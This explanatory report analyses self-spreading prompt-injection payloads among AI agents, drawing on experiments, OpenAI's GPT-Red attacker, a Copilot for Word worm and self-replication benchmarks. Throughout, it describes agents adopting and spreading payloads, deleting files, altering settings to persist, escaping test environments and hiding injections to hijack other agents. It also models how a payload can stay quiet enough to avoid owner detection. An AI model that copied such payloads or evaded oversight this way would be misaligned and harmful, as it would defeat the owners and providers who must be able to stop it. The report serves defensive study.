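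In one run about whales, Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. In a run about AI supremacy, Gemini 3 Flash agents dropped their coding tasks, wrote manifestos and changed settings to keep the payload in place. Such changes were fairly common, but an agent went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted the experiment in only 1 of 20 trials. Infected agents often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started out uninfected.

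The payload spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, which could then reach the others. That teammate usually failed to pass it on. Many companies would have a similar layout, with a few agents that read outside messages and many more that can be reached only through them.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment used the harness modelled on OpenClaw, in which agents meet in pairs and keep only their files afterwards. The researchers planted the payload in one agent's startup file and ran a fixed number of separate meetings between that agent and new ones. They divided each later round of meetings evenly among the agents infected in the previous round. A new agent counted as infected if its files contained both the payload's content and instructions likely to make it spread the payload later.

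Four of the payloads told agents to take a specific action: create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark the files in a programming project, delete files from the user's home folder, or install software from an unknown source. All four spread with both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their infection rates stayed about the same from hop to hop, apart from a small drop at the second. A fifth payload, meant to steal secrets, repeatedly failed with Haiku but had some success with Gemini.

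The successful payloads presented the action as helpful. The one that deleted files, for instance, described them as clutter left by a previous user. The agents may therefore have failed to recognize the harm rather than been willing to cause it. Some agents read the installation script before running it, and these were less likely to carry out the action as specified.

The payload's location made a large difference. The table shows what happened in meetings between a host and a new agent, in percent.

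| Where the host kept the payload | Share of hosts | New agent infected | Host failed to pass it on | New agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Startup file | 88 | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Other files | 12 | 17 | 68 | 14 |

Hosts that kept the payload somewhere other than a startup file usually missed or ignored the instruction to spread it when they restarted. Among meetings in which the host made a proper attempt, the success rates were much closer, at 71 percent for startup files and 55 percent for other files. A startup file therefore helps a payload spread mainly because the host reads it at every start.

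The infection rate averaged about 50 percent across both kinds of host, so each host would need to meet only about two new agents for the payload to keep spreading. But the agents in these meetings had little else to do, could talk for ten or more turns, and ran models that the researchers had chosen partly because they were easy to infect.

### Which agents refused

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these payloads. Even when the researchers planted one in its startup file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. They also tried and failed to develop a harmless payload that would work on Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant too, but less so when its startup file was blank. Both models objected to the self-copying, whatever the payload's aim.

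GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, although both had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. Resisting an extreme ideology is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to copy a payload that asks for a small chore.

Giving agents a programming task lowered the infection rate, mainly by distracting the hosts. A host would restart, find its unfinished project and not mention the payload. This protection may weaken as models improve, because a better model is less likely to neglect one of two tasks. A strong personality did not protect against these payloads. One agent instructed to talk like a pirate accepted the payload and promised, in pirate dialect, to pass it on.

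Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers told them they were talking through a social network for agents. Some then pointed out that they couldn't verify the sender, or that a request to pass a message along was itself a warning sign.

The warning that made agents almost immune was a single paragraph in the startup file about self-spreading patterns of thought. It still worked after the researchers tried to develop payloads to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the host to remove the payload from its startup file. A warning can therefore lower the infection rate and shorten the time a payload lasts. Warnings did much less in *AgentWorm*, where hosts could keep trying.

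### Social networks, simulated and real

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of Moltbook, called Clawstagram, in which a payload had to spread through public posts. The same selection method produced no payload that spread by persuasion. Agents were more distrustful there, and unrelated posts competed with the payload for their attention. Even when a post infected its first reader, that agent's own posts diluted the payload too much for it to spread further. One payload spread moderately well among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but it relied partly on ordinary malware to change the startup file, which removed the need to persuade the next agent.

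They then examined posts on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread ideas in this way, but no evidence that any had been very successful. This agrees with the simulation. However, posts don't show what agents have written in their private files, so the search could have missed a payload that spread by another route.

An attacker also has little reason to use a self-copying payload on a public forum, where any agent can read any post and ordinary spam is enough. Copying is more useful when the attacker can reach the target only through other agents, as in a company where one agent reads customers' emails and another, several steps away, controls payments.

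### Drift and exact copying

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the ideological payloads for up to ten hops, continuing each chain as long as agents were still passing something on. They questioned each host to find out whether it still held the original ideology. In some chains the ideology faded while the infection rate stayed the same.

Later hosts of one payload about AI rights dropped its position on rights and passed on only an invitation to treat other minds as real. A payload about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on the Linux operating system. Part of the change came from OpenClaw's default startup file, which many agents were reluctant to overwrite. The payload about AI supremacy, for example, picked up that file's advice to be resourceful and direct. The rest happened as each agent put the message in its own words and tended to make it more acceptable.

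Rewording therefore barely reduces the number of hosts but can greatly reduce what a parasitic AI does through them. If each host has a 90 percent chance of preserving the aim when it rewords the payload, the aim has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten hops (0.9¹⁰).

Selection favoured payloads that asked for exact copies, which got around this. The researchers compare them to quines, programs that print their own code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole startup file with such a text. Haiku 4.5 did so less readily, so the ideological payloads that worked on it used separate files. In the experiments with specific actions, exact copying kept the content and the infection rate fairly stable. Copies sometimes changed, and longer runs showed some evidence of adaptation, as variants that spread better were selected.

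An exact copy is easier to recognize than a paraphrase because a company that finds one can search every mailbox and memory file for the same passage. The filter that caught Morris II worked similarly. The request for an exact copy can also expose the payload, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro identified such a request as typical of a computer worm. A parasitic AI would avoid both problems if its hosts could restate its aim accurately in new words each time. More capable models can probably do this better, but they may also be more likely to detect the parasitic aim.

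Many of the payloads shared an odd style, with talk of resonance, nodes, echoes and consciousness, much like the chatbot personas Lopez collected. The style came largely from the model that wrote them. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96 percent of Kimi's unselected payloads and 99 percent of the successful ones, so selection barely changed how common these themes were. Removing the style made payloads less effective on average, especially the harmful ones, but some spread well without it. A filter for this language would catch many of the payloads in the study, but an attacker could easily write a payload in plain office prose.

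Unusual instructions can also appear and disappear without an attacker. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a case that OpenAI found during training. During compaction, a model added instructions to its summary telling itself that it was free and owed companies no obedience. It then resumed its programming task as if nothing had happened, and a later summary omitted the instructions. OpenAI saw this extremely rarely, and in a different training run from the one that produced GPT-6 Astra.

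### Training against an automated attacker

To make its models harder to manipulate, OpenAI trained another model to attack them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the method, called self-play:

1. GPT-Red, the attacking model, controls one part of a simulated task, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file.
2. It writes an injection, and a defending model works on the task.
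3. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
4. Both models improve, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

Without the reward for finishing its task, the defender could protect itself by refusing everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported no loss of ordinary ability.

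In scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

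GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on these attacks, failed against only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The success rate of one type of attack fell from more than 95 percent on GPT-5.1 to less than 10 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that stronger injections still succeeded 3.8 percent of the time.

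The 0.05 percent figure probably underestimates the risk from a parasitic AI. A payload in an email or file is an indirect injection, and for those OpenAI says only that its latest model resisted more than 97 percent of attacks on several tests. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks by GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red was weak at attacks that take several turns of conversation. The payloads in *Mind Viruses* spread this way, with one agent gradually winning over another.

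### Injections that copy themselves

While training GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the attacker a second goal of making the target repeat the injection where other people or agents could read it. OpenAI found working examples on June 27, 2026 and described them that September in a post called *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI focused on tasks involving connected services such as email and calendars.

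In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to reply to a personal trainer's office and arrange a session. The assistant's reply quoted the whole original email, including the injection. In another, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Cross describes a third, in which a false note about earlier work led an agent to remove a security scan from the script that builds a program.

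The attacker and the target in the email and file examples were both research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. But an attack in Slack, a workplace chat service, also worked on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 followed a series of messages that seemed relevant, moved further from its user's request with each one, and then reposted the injection.

Each example involves a single agent making a copy, so none shows that later agents would keep copying the text. The email example suggests that exact copying may be harder to spot than it seems. People and email programs constantly quote earlier messages, so a filter that flagged every repeated passage would flag much of an office's mail.

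OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals in training future models, which it expects to resist such attacks better. CBINEWS says the training might instead teach models to copy injections less visibly, but gives no evidence that this has happened. The attacking models are themselves a risk, and *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs experiments with them in its most heavily protected research clusters.

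### One success in a hundred attempts

A low failure rate can still be a problem if an attacker gets many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 3.8 percent, 100 attempts have about a 98 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 18 attempts are enough for an even chance. If p is 0.05 percent, 100 attempts have about a 5 percent chance, and it takes nearly 1,400 attempts to reach an even chance.

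Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A model that refuses a text once will probably refuse it again, especially if the rest of its context hasn't changed. In an extreme case, 3.8 percent of agents might always accept a payload while the others never do. Sending it to one agent 100 times would then have a 3.8 percent chance of success, rather than the 98 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

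Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal can improve the next attempt, and will send the most successful payload instead of an average one. The published rates are averages over many attacks, and a single attack could succeed far more often than the average. Many agents also run the same model, so a payload that works on one is more likely to work on the rest.

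The average number of new hosts doesn't depend on whether infections are independent of one another, as long as each contact is with a different agent. The host in the earlier example meets 4 agents a day for 10 days, or 40 in all. At an infection rate of 3.8 percent, its reproduction number is 1.5 and the payload spreads. At 0.05 percent it is 0.02, so almost every chain would end with the first host.

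### Copilot for Word

On July 28, 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed a self-copying injection in Microsoft's widely used Copilot for Word. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, explains that the instructions were in tiny white text on a white background. This hid them from people but not from Copilot, which discards text colour and size before processing a document.

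When someone used the infected document as a source for a new one, Copilot could follow the hidden instructions and copy them into the new file. That file could then infect others in the same way, even if the original document no longer existed. The instructions could also change the content. In an example from The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, they halve the figures in a financial report.

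Måløy had told Microsoft about the problem in March, 144 days before the disclosure. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Microsoft tried two fixes in that time, including an upgrade to a newer model. Måløy could still reproduce the attack. He withheld the exact text.

One researcher demonstrated this attack, and there is no sign that the payload has spread among real users. The demonstration shows that the attack can work in a finished product, but not how often it would. The spread would also depend on how often people reuse documents. If half of all reuses produced an infected copy, people would have to reuse each infected document more than twice on average for the infection to grow. At the 3.8 percent that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have to reuse each one about 26 times. Few reports are reused that often,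 but a company template might be.

### How far training can go

The best evidence that stronger models will refuse comes from recent Claude models. In December 2025, targeted injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 more than three times in ten, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and none succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test but had no access to the scenarios. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate check can block an agent's actions, so the result isn't due to the models alone.

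If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would suggest a true rate below about 0.4 percent. But there was an average of ten attempts per scenario, and attempts at the same scenario may turn out the same way. If each scenario counts as only one independent test, the true rate could be as high as 4 percent, which would be enough for the payload in the earlier example to spread.

An open challenge gave a similar result with an older model. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts failed. The agent had a few short rules about email, including one against changing its own files. Nobody was trying to make it copy a payload, but the result suggests that a good model with clear rules can withstand many amateur attacks.

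One argument against relying on training is that models can misjudge where text comes from. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models pay more attention to a passage's style than to the markers that identify its source, so text that resembles a model's own reasoning can gain authority it shouldn't have. This matters particularly for parasitic AI, because its payload may reach the model in notes that the agent wrote itself. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

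Training can also miss attacks that don't look like instructions. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode that worked 80 percent of the time. The agent ran hostile code hidden among ordinary-looking files, so there was no obvious command for the model to refuse. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger advised using a sandbox.

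Asking a person to approve each action isn't a dependable alternative. Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers in which only 13.6 percent refused a clearly dangerous command that had been slipped into their work. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands.

Better models can also write better attacks, as GPT-Red's lead over human testers shows. During a security test in July 2026, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 with its safety filters off attacked a real software project it had mistaken for part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, found that the agent had hidden an injection in a bug report in a failed attempt to take over other coding agents.

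Much of the disagreement comes from applying one standard to both ceilings. Training can stop a payload from spreading without being perfect, because it only has to keep each host from producing more than one other on average, which in the earlier example means an infection rate below 2.5 percent. Preventing harm through a single host is much harder, since an agent with access to a company's payroll has to fail only once. The evidence supports fairly optimistic estimates of the number of hosts, at least among agents running the best models, but gives much less support to the idea that owners can safely give such a model unlimited authority.

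### Cheaper models and the end of 2028

Many agents don't run the best models. Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, all small models from leading companies, copied payloads in these studies. Open-weight models also did badly in *AgentWorm*, and DeepSeek V4-Pro accepted most planted memories even with a simple warning and markers. The product matters as well as the model. Antipov cites a test in which 10 of 11 popular coding agents were vulnerable to at least some hostile instructions in project files.

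A fairly small group of weak agents could keep a payload going. Suppose that a share s of all agents accept it half the time, that the others always refuse, and that each host meets 40 agents at random. The reproduction number is then

R = 40 × s × 0.5 = 20s

and it exceeds 1 if more than 5 percent of agents are weak. Better training of the leading models wouldn't change this unless owners of the weaker ones switched.

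As of December 2026, the best-defended agents refuse nearly every injection in published tests, while many cheaper ones remain easy to infect. The best agents have improved quickly, but the sixfold improvement that OpenAI reported over four months is a poor basis for a forecast. If that rate continued until the end of 2028, failures would become more than 400,000 times rarer, which would require attackers to stop improving.

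If the success rate of strong attacks instead halves every year from 3.8 percent in July 2026, it will be about 0.7 percent at the end of 2028. The host that meets 40 agents would then have a reproduction number of about 0.3. But if the number of agents each host meets also doubles every year, the two trends cancel out and the reproduction number stays at 1.5.

Accurate copying will probably become less of an obstacle over the same period, because agents increasingly pass on whole files and links, which don't change from hop to hop. Hosts will probably become less willing to carry and copy the text, though unevenly. Developers of agent software could help the weaker models without waiting for better training by including a short warning in the default startup file. This would add only a few dozen tokens per session and would also cover agents whose owners never change their settings.

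## Dependence on model providers, owners and money

Even after a host agrees to carry it, a payload has no model or computer of its own, so every reply, plan and copy comes from a machine that someone else can switch off. For most hosts, the model runs in a provider's data centre and the harness runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, and someone has to pay for both. The model provider, the hosting company, a payment service or the owner can therefore stop a host.

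### Four ways to cut off a host

The model provider is the company best placed to find the payload, because the harness sends the provider that text every time the host acts on it. After finding one copy, the provider can search other customers' requests for the same passage, block the requests that contain it and train its next model to refuse them. Privacy agreements may limit how much of its customers' text the provider can keep or search.

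A provider can act very quickly if it doesn't have to be selective. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included, without warning. A provider that couldn't tell infected agents from healthy ones would similarly have to choose between leaving the payload alone and stopping the work of customers who had done nothing wrong.

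OpenAI was slower but more precise with the "awakened" chatbot personas that Lopez studied. It first trained its models not to support them, then sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat product despite protests. Users still have the prompts, but pasting them into another model doesn't reliably recreate the same character. OpenAI succeeded partly because it controlled the weights and the hardware, and partly because no other company hosted the personas.

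A payload that works on several companies' models is harder to cut off this way, because an agent blocked by one provider can switch to another. A host can also split a suspicious job into requests that each look harmless. If the reproduction number is 2 and agents mix evenly, a block by providers that serve 40 percent of agents lowers it only to 1.2. Stopping the spread would take a block by providers that serve more than half of all agents.

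A hosting company can see how much traffic a server sends, where the traffic goes and who pays for the server. It can shut the server down within minutes, but it needs a reason to do so. An agent uses little computing power and looks much like any other web application that sends requests to a model provider. Hosting companies could examine servers that make such requests unusually often, though many of these would belong to ordinary businesses. If an agent runs on its owner's Mac Mini, no hosting company is involved.

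Spreading the work over many machines weakens this cut-off further. In early 2026 a project called Moltbunker advertised a network where agents could run and copy themselves with no central operator. It was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version would leave investigators with no single company to approach. Ordinary malware has survived the loss of its servers. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers behind the Emotet malware and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

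A payment service sees amounts and recipients but none of the text. It can decline a card payment in seconds, but this does little against a typical parasitic AI, because the owner pays the model bill as usual and nothing looks odd. Payments matter more if the payload needs something the owner hasn't bought, such as a server, because identity checks are then an obstacle. Free hosting plans reduce the need for money, though, and cryptocurrency avoids some of the checks.

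The owner can see the most, including the agent's files, messages and bill, and can stop the agent in seconds and revoke its tokens. But this removes only one host, and the owner has to notice something first.

### A smaller and smaller item on the bill

A host that works for a payload uses extra tokens, and an owner who pays by the token may notice the cost. This sign of infection is getting harder to spot as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess for the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later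 it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that is much faster than the average rate.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall in cost at about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold over four quarters (1 ÷ 0.53⁴). According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of achieving a score falls about 66 percent a quarter when that score first becomes possible, but only 32 percent a quarter after two years, which is still nearly fivefold a year.

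Suppose an owner spends $1,500 a month on a coding agent. @IT reports that Uber set this amount as its monthly limit per employee for each tool after using up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. If a payload's work adds $150, the bill rises by 10 percent, and there is a fair chance the owner will ask why. The table shows what the same payload work would cost later, assuming the owner still spends $1,500 a month but gets more or better work for it.

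| Date | Cost of the payload's work if prices fall 13-fold a year | If they fall 32 percent a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $150 (10% of $1,500) | $150 (10%) |
| December 2027 | $12 (0.8%) | $32 (2.1%) |
| December 2028 | $0.89 (0.06%) | $7 (0.5%) |

In either case the payload's share is well below the normal variation in a monthly bill. But the estimate is for benchmark scores, and companies may train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks, so the cost of messy work by agents could fall more slowly. The host also runs whatever model its owner chose. If the owner always uses the newest and most expensive one, the payload's tokens cost the full price too, unless the harness lets the host hand the work to a cheaper model.

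Owners with a flat monthly subscription wouldn't see a higher bill even now. They might reach their plan's usage limit a little sooner, but they could easily attribute that to a busy week.

### How much to take from a host

Lower prices let a parasitic AI do more through each host before anyone notices, but greater activity still raises the risk. The owner may see unfamiliar messages, slower work or an early end to the month's allowance. A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Let c be the number of new agents that a host contacts per day, and let the owner's daily chance of finding and removing the payload be

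h = a + bc²

Here a is the chance that a routine check finds it, however quiet it is, and b is how strongly its activity gives it away. Squaring c means that doubling the activity more than doubles the extra risk. This seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. The payload lasts an average of 1/h days, so with an infection rate of p the reproduction number is

R = pc / (a + bc²)

The table uses the same 5 percent infection rate, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.005. The row with four contacts a day matches the earlier example.

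| New agents contacted per day | Daily chance of removal | Average days before removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 34% | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The most successful payload in this model contacts two agents a day. One that contacts more loses its host too soon. If payloads vary and nobody directs them, those with moderate contact rates should leave the most copies, so an established parasitic AI might be fairly quiet.

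In the model, the highest possible R is p ÷ (2√(ab)). If cheaper computing makes each contact half as conspicuous, b falls to a quarter of its value, and R peaks at 5 with four contacts a day. Owners can counter this by raising a. With the original b, R can't exceed 1 at any level of activity if routine checks have a 12.5 percent chance of finding the payload each day. These checks have to look at the agent's files and messages, because a quiet payload adds too little to the bill to be noticed.

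Recent incidents suggest that owners may take much longer than eight days. In July 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* reported that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ingram writes in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* that the models' internet access had gone unnoticed for a significant time. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company took about two months to detect and report one of them.

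Neither case involved a parasitic AI, but both companies make the models and presumably keep better records of their agents than Nadia's design firm would. If R is 2 and each round of infections takes about ten days, a two-month delay allows six rounds, and the last round is 64 times as large as the original group of hosts.

### When the AI stops being weightless

All four cut-offs exist because a parasitic AI leaves the model behind, which also makes it very small. With a history and a list of jobs, an OpenClaw agent's 50 KB of files might grow to 1 MB. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 TB, a million times as much. At 10 megabits per second, a slow home connection, the upload times are:

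1 MB: 8,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 0.8 seconds

1 TB: 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

The first transfer finishes too quickly for an owner to interrupt, but the second takes long enough for an owner to notice. This difference matters less in a data centre, where a one-gigabit-per-second connection moves 1 TB in just over two hours. It also matters less for open-weight models, because an agent can download a public copy on the new machine without uploading anything from the old one.

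Suitable hardware is harder to get. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the weights of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, take up about 1.56 TB. The developers of vLLM, a program for running such models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Few owners have such hardware in the office, and a stranger who started using it would probably be noticed.

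An AI can lose its dependence on others gradually. An agent that copies its own files to a rented server no longer needs a host, but it still needs a model provider, a hosting company and money. Once it runs its own copy of a model's weights on hardware it controls, the provider can no longer cut it off, though the hosting company or the hardware's rightful owner still can.

A payload can also escape a provider's oversight without growing to include model weights. If an owner runs an open-weight model on a personal computer, no outside company sees what the agent reads, so only the owner is in a position to find a payload that reaches it.

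### Tests of agents that copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how close models are to operating without a host. Its *RepliBench*, introduced in April 2025, divides the problem into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running beyond human control. An agent that rents access to its model doesn't need to obtain the weights, so its chances of operating without a host depend on the other three abilities.

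AISI tested seven leading models in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance in nine of the 20 groups. Models handled cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency transfers well, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed an identity check that required a matching selfie and ID card. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some attempts failed because a model detected the simulation and refused to continue, or reported success without doing anything.

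AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were still better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them going. *RepliBench* tests each step separately and in simplified form, whereas a real agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

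These results are also old, and time horizons have grown several-fold since. Today's models can probably keep a server running. Identity checks may be easier to pass too, since AISI expected better image generators to help.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, reported that agents could break into a computer, install a model's weights and a copy of their own harness, and start the copy running. The copy could then attack another machine. An agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, depending on the weakness it had to exploit. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent, as did GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in about 5 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

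Claude and GPT agents can't access their own weights, so in these tests they installed Qwen. The 81 percent success rate applies only to making the first copy, which would presumably succeed at Qwen's rate of 19 percent. At that rate, each copy would have to attack more than five machines on average for the population to grow, and each machine would need a suitable weakness and a processor able to run the model.

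Palisade deliberately made the machines vulnerable and prompted the agents to copy themselves, so the results measure whether agents can self-replicate, not whether they are inclined to. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking methods than about an AI spreading on its own.

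Another experiment used an "awakened" persona from Reddit to test whether a character can move to a new model and stay the same. Researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o to support the persona. They then gave the persona Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a helper and access to a model-training service. The persona specified what a successor should keep, and the two models produced 50 example conversations. The researchers then trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4o on those conversations.

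The new model favored the persona over other identities. The researchers had it rate the persona and six others on a scale from −2 to 2, with no prompt describing the persona. It rated the persona 1.38 points above the average of the others, while ordinary GPT-4o rated it 1.08 points below. The same conversations barely changed Llama 3.3, a different company's model, where the persona's lead over that average rose from 0.25 to 0.42 points.

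The researchers also had the original persona pick out its own answers from pairs. It was right 58 percent of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52 percent against Llama, which is close to guessing. The test gives little evidence of what training added, because both models also had the persona's written description in their context windows, and that description alone was enough to mislead the original. When ordinary GPT-4o received the description without any training, the original picked GPT-4o's answers over its own 78 percent of the time.

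The researchers also supplied the first trained model, the helper and the training access, so the persona was far from self-sufficient. The experiment suggests that a parasitic AI's aim could survive the deletion of every file if a host with access to a training service built that aim into a model's weights. However, the company running the service would see the training examples and hold the finished model.

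### Lesser threat or early stage

Agents made of text are probably less dangerous than models that copy their own weights. A model able to steal its weights and run them elsewhere would have to be very capable, and by then a serious loss of human control would be possible. An agent that copies a few files needs much less skill and still depends on companies that can cut it off. The likely harms, such as scams, spam and stolen computing time, resemble those of computer viruses, which cause large financial losses and damage trust but don't threaten civilization.

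Because of the same low requirements, copying by text will probably cause trouble first. Text is also easy to change. Adding a line to a startup file creates a new variant, and the variants that spread best will become more common. But most variants may be worse than the original, and whole lineages can die out.

The opposing view is that the two threats will merge. No single provider can stop an agent that can move between providers or fall back on an open-weight model. The agent could also divide its work, using an open-weight model for anything a provider might flag and a stronger commercial model for narrow technical jobs. Once agents can reliably run models on machines they control, an agent with a harmful aim would have good reason to do so.

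Much of the debate over this in early 2026 depended on open-weight models being poor at long tasks. If only a few companies' models could keep such an agent running, those companies could stop the first wave. That protection has weakened as open-weight models have improved.

For parasitic AI, the merger will probably be partial. A payload that carried model weights would lose its small size and low profile, which are its main advantages, and would need expensive hardware. It can get much of the same benefit without carrying weights when it reaches agents whose owners already run open-weight models. The threats are more likely to merge when a highly capable agent tries to continue a long plan after its host's owner has switched it off.

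### How far behind open-weight models are

The power providers keep therefore depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of benchmarks and finds the first closed model that reached that score. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated the gap using METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the models' hacking skills, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compares their overall ability.

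| Open-weight model | What the estimate measures | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Fitted trend | Time horizon, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long ones | AISI |
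| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, mid-2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |

The lag has probably shrunk a little. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks through most of 2025. But the lag on any given day depends on who released a model last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and that lag has grown by one day each day since.

Mozilla also calculated that open-weight models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in the summer of 2027. This seems unlikely, because the trends cover a short period and the companies with the best closed models have stronger ones they haven't released.

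Tom's Hardware reports that cheap open-weight models made up eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. Customers there still depend on a company to run the model, and that company can cut them off. But several companies can offer the same weights, so a customer refused by one may just switch to another. AISI points out that when a model runs on private machines, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safety training.

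If the lag stays between three and seven months, the best open-weight models at the end of 2028 will match closed models released between late May and late September of that year. Under the earlier projections, their time horizons would be roughly 260 to 2,000 hours, or 8 to 60 hours after dividing by Naam's factor of 33 to allow for messier work.

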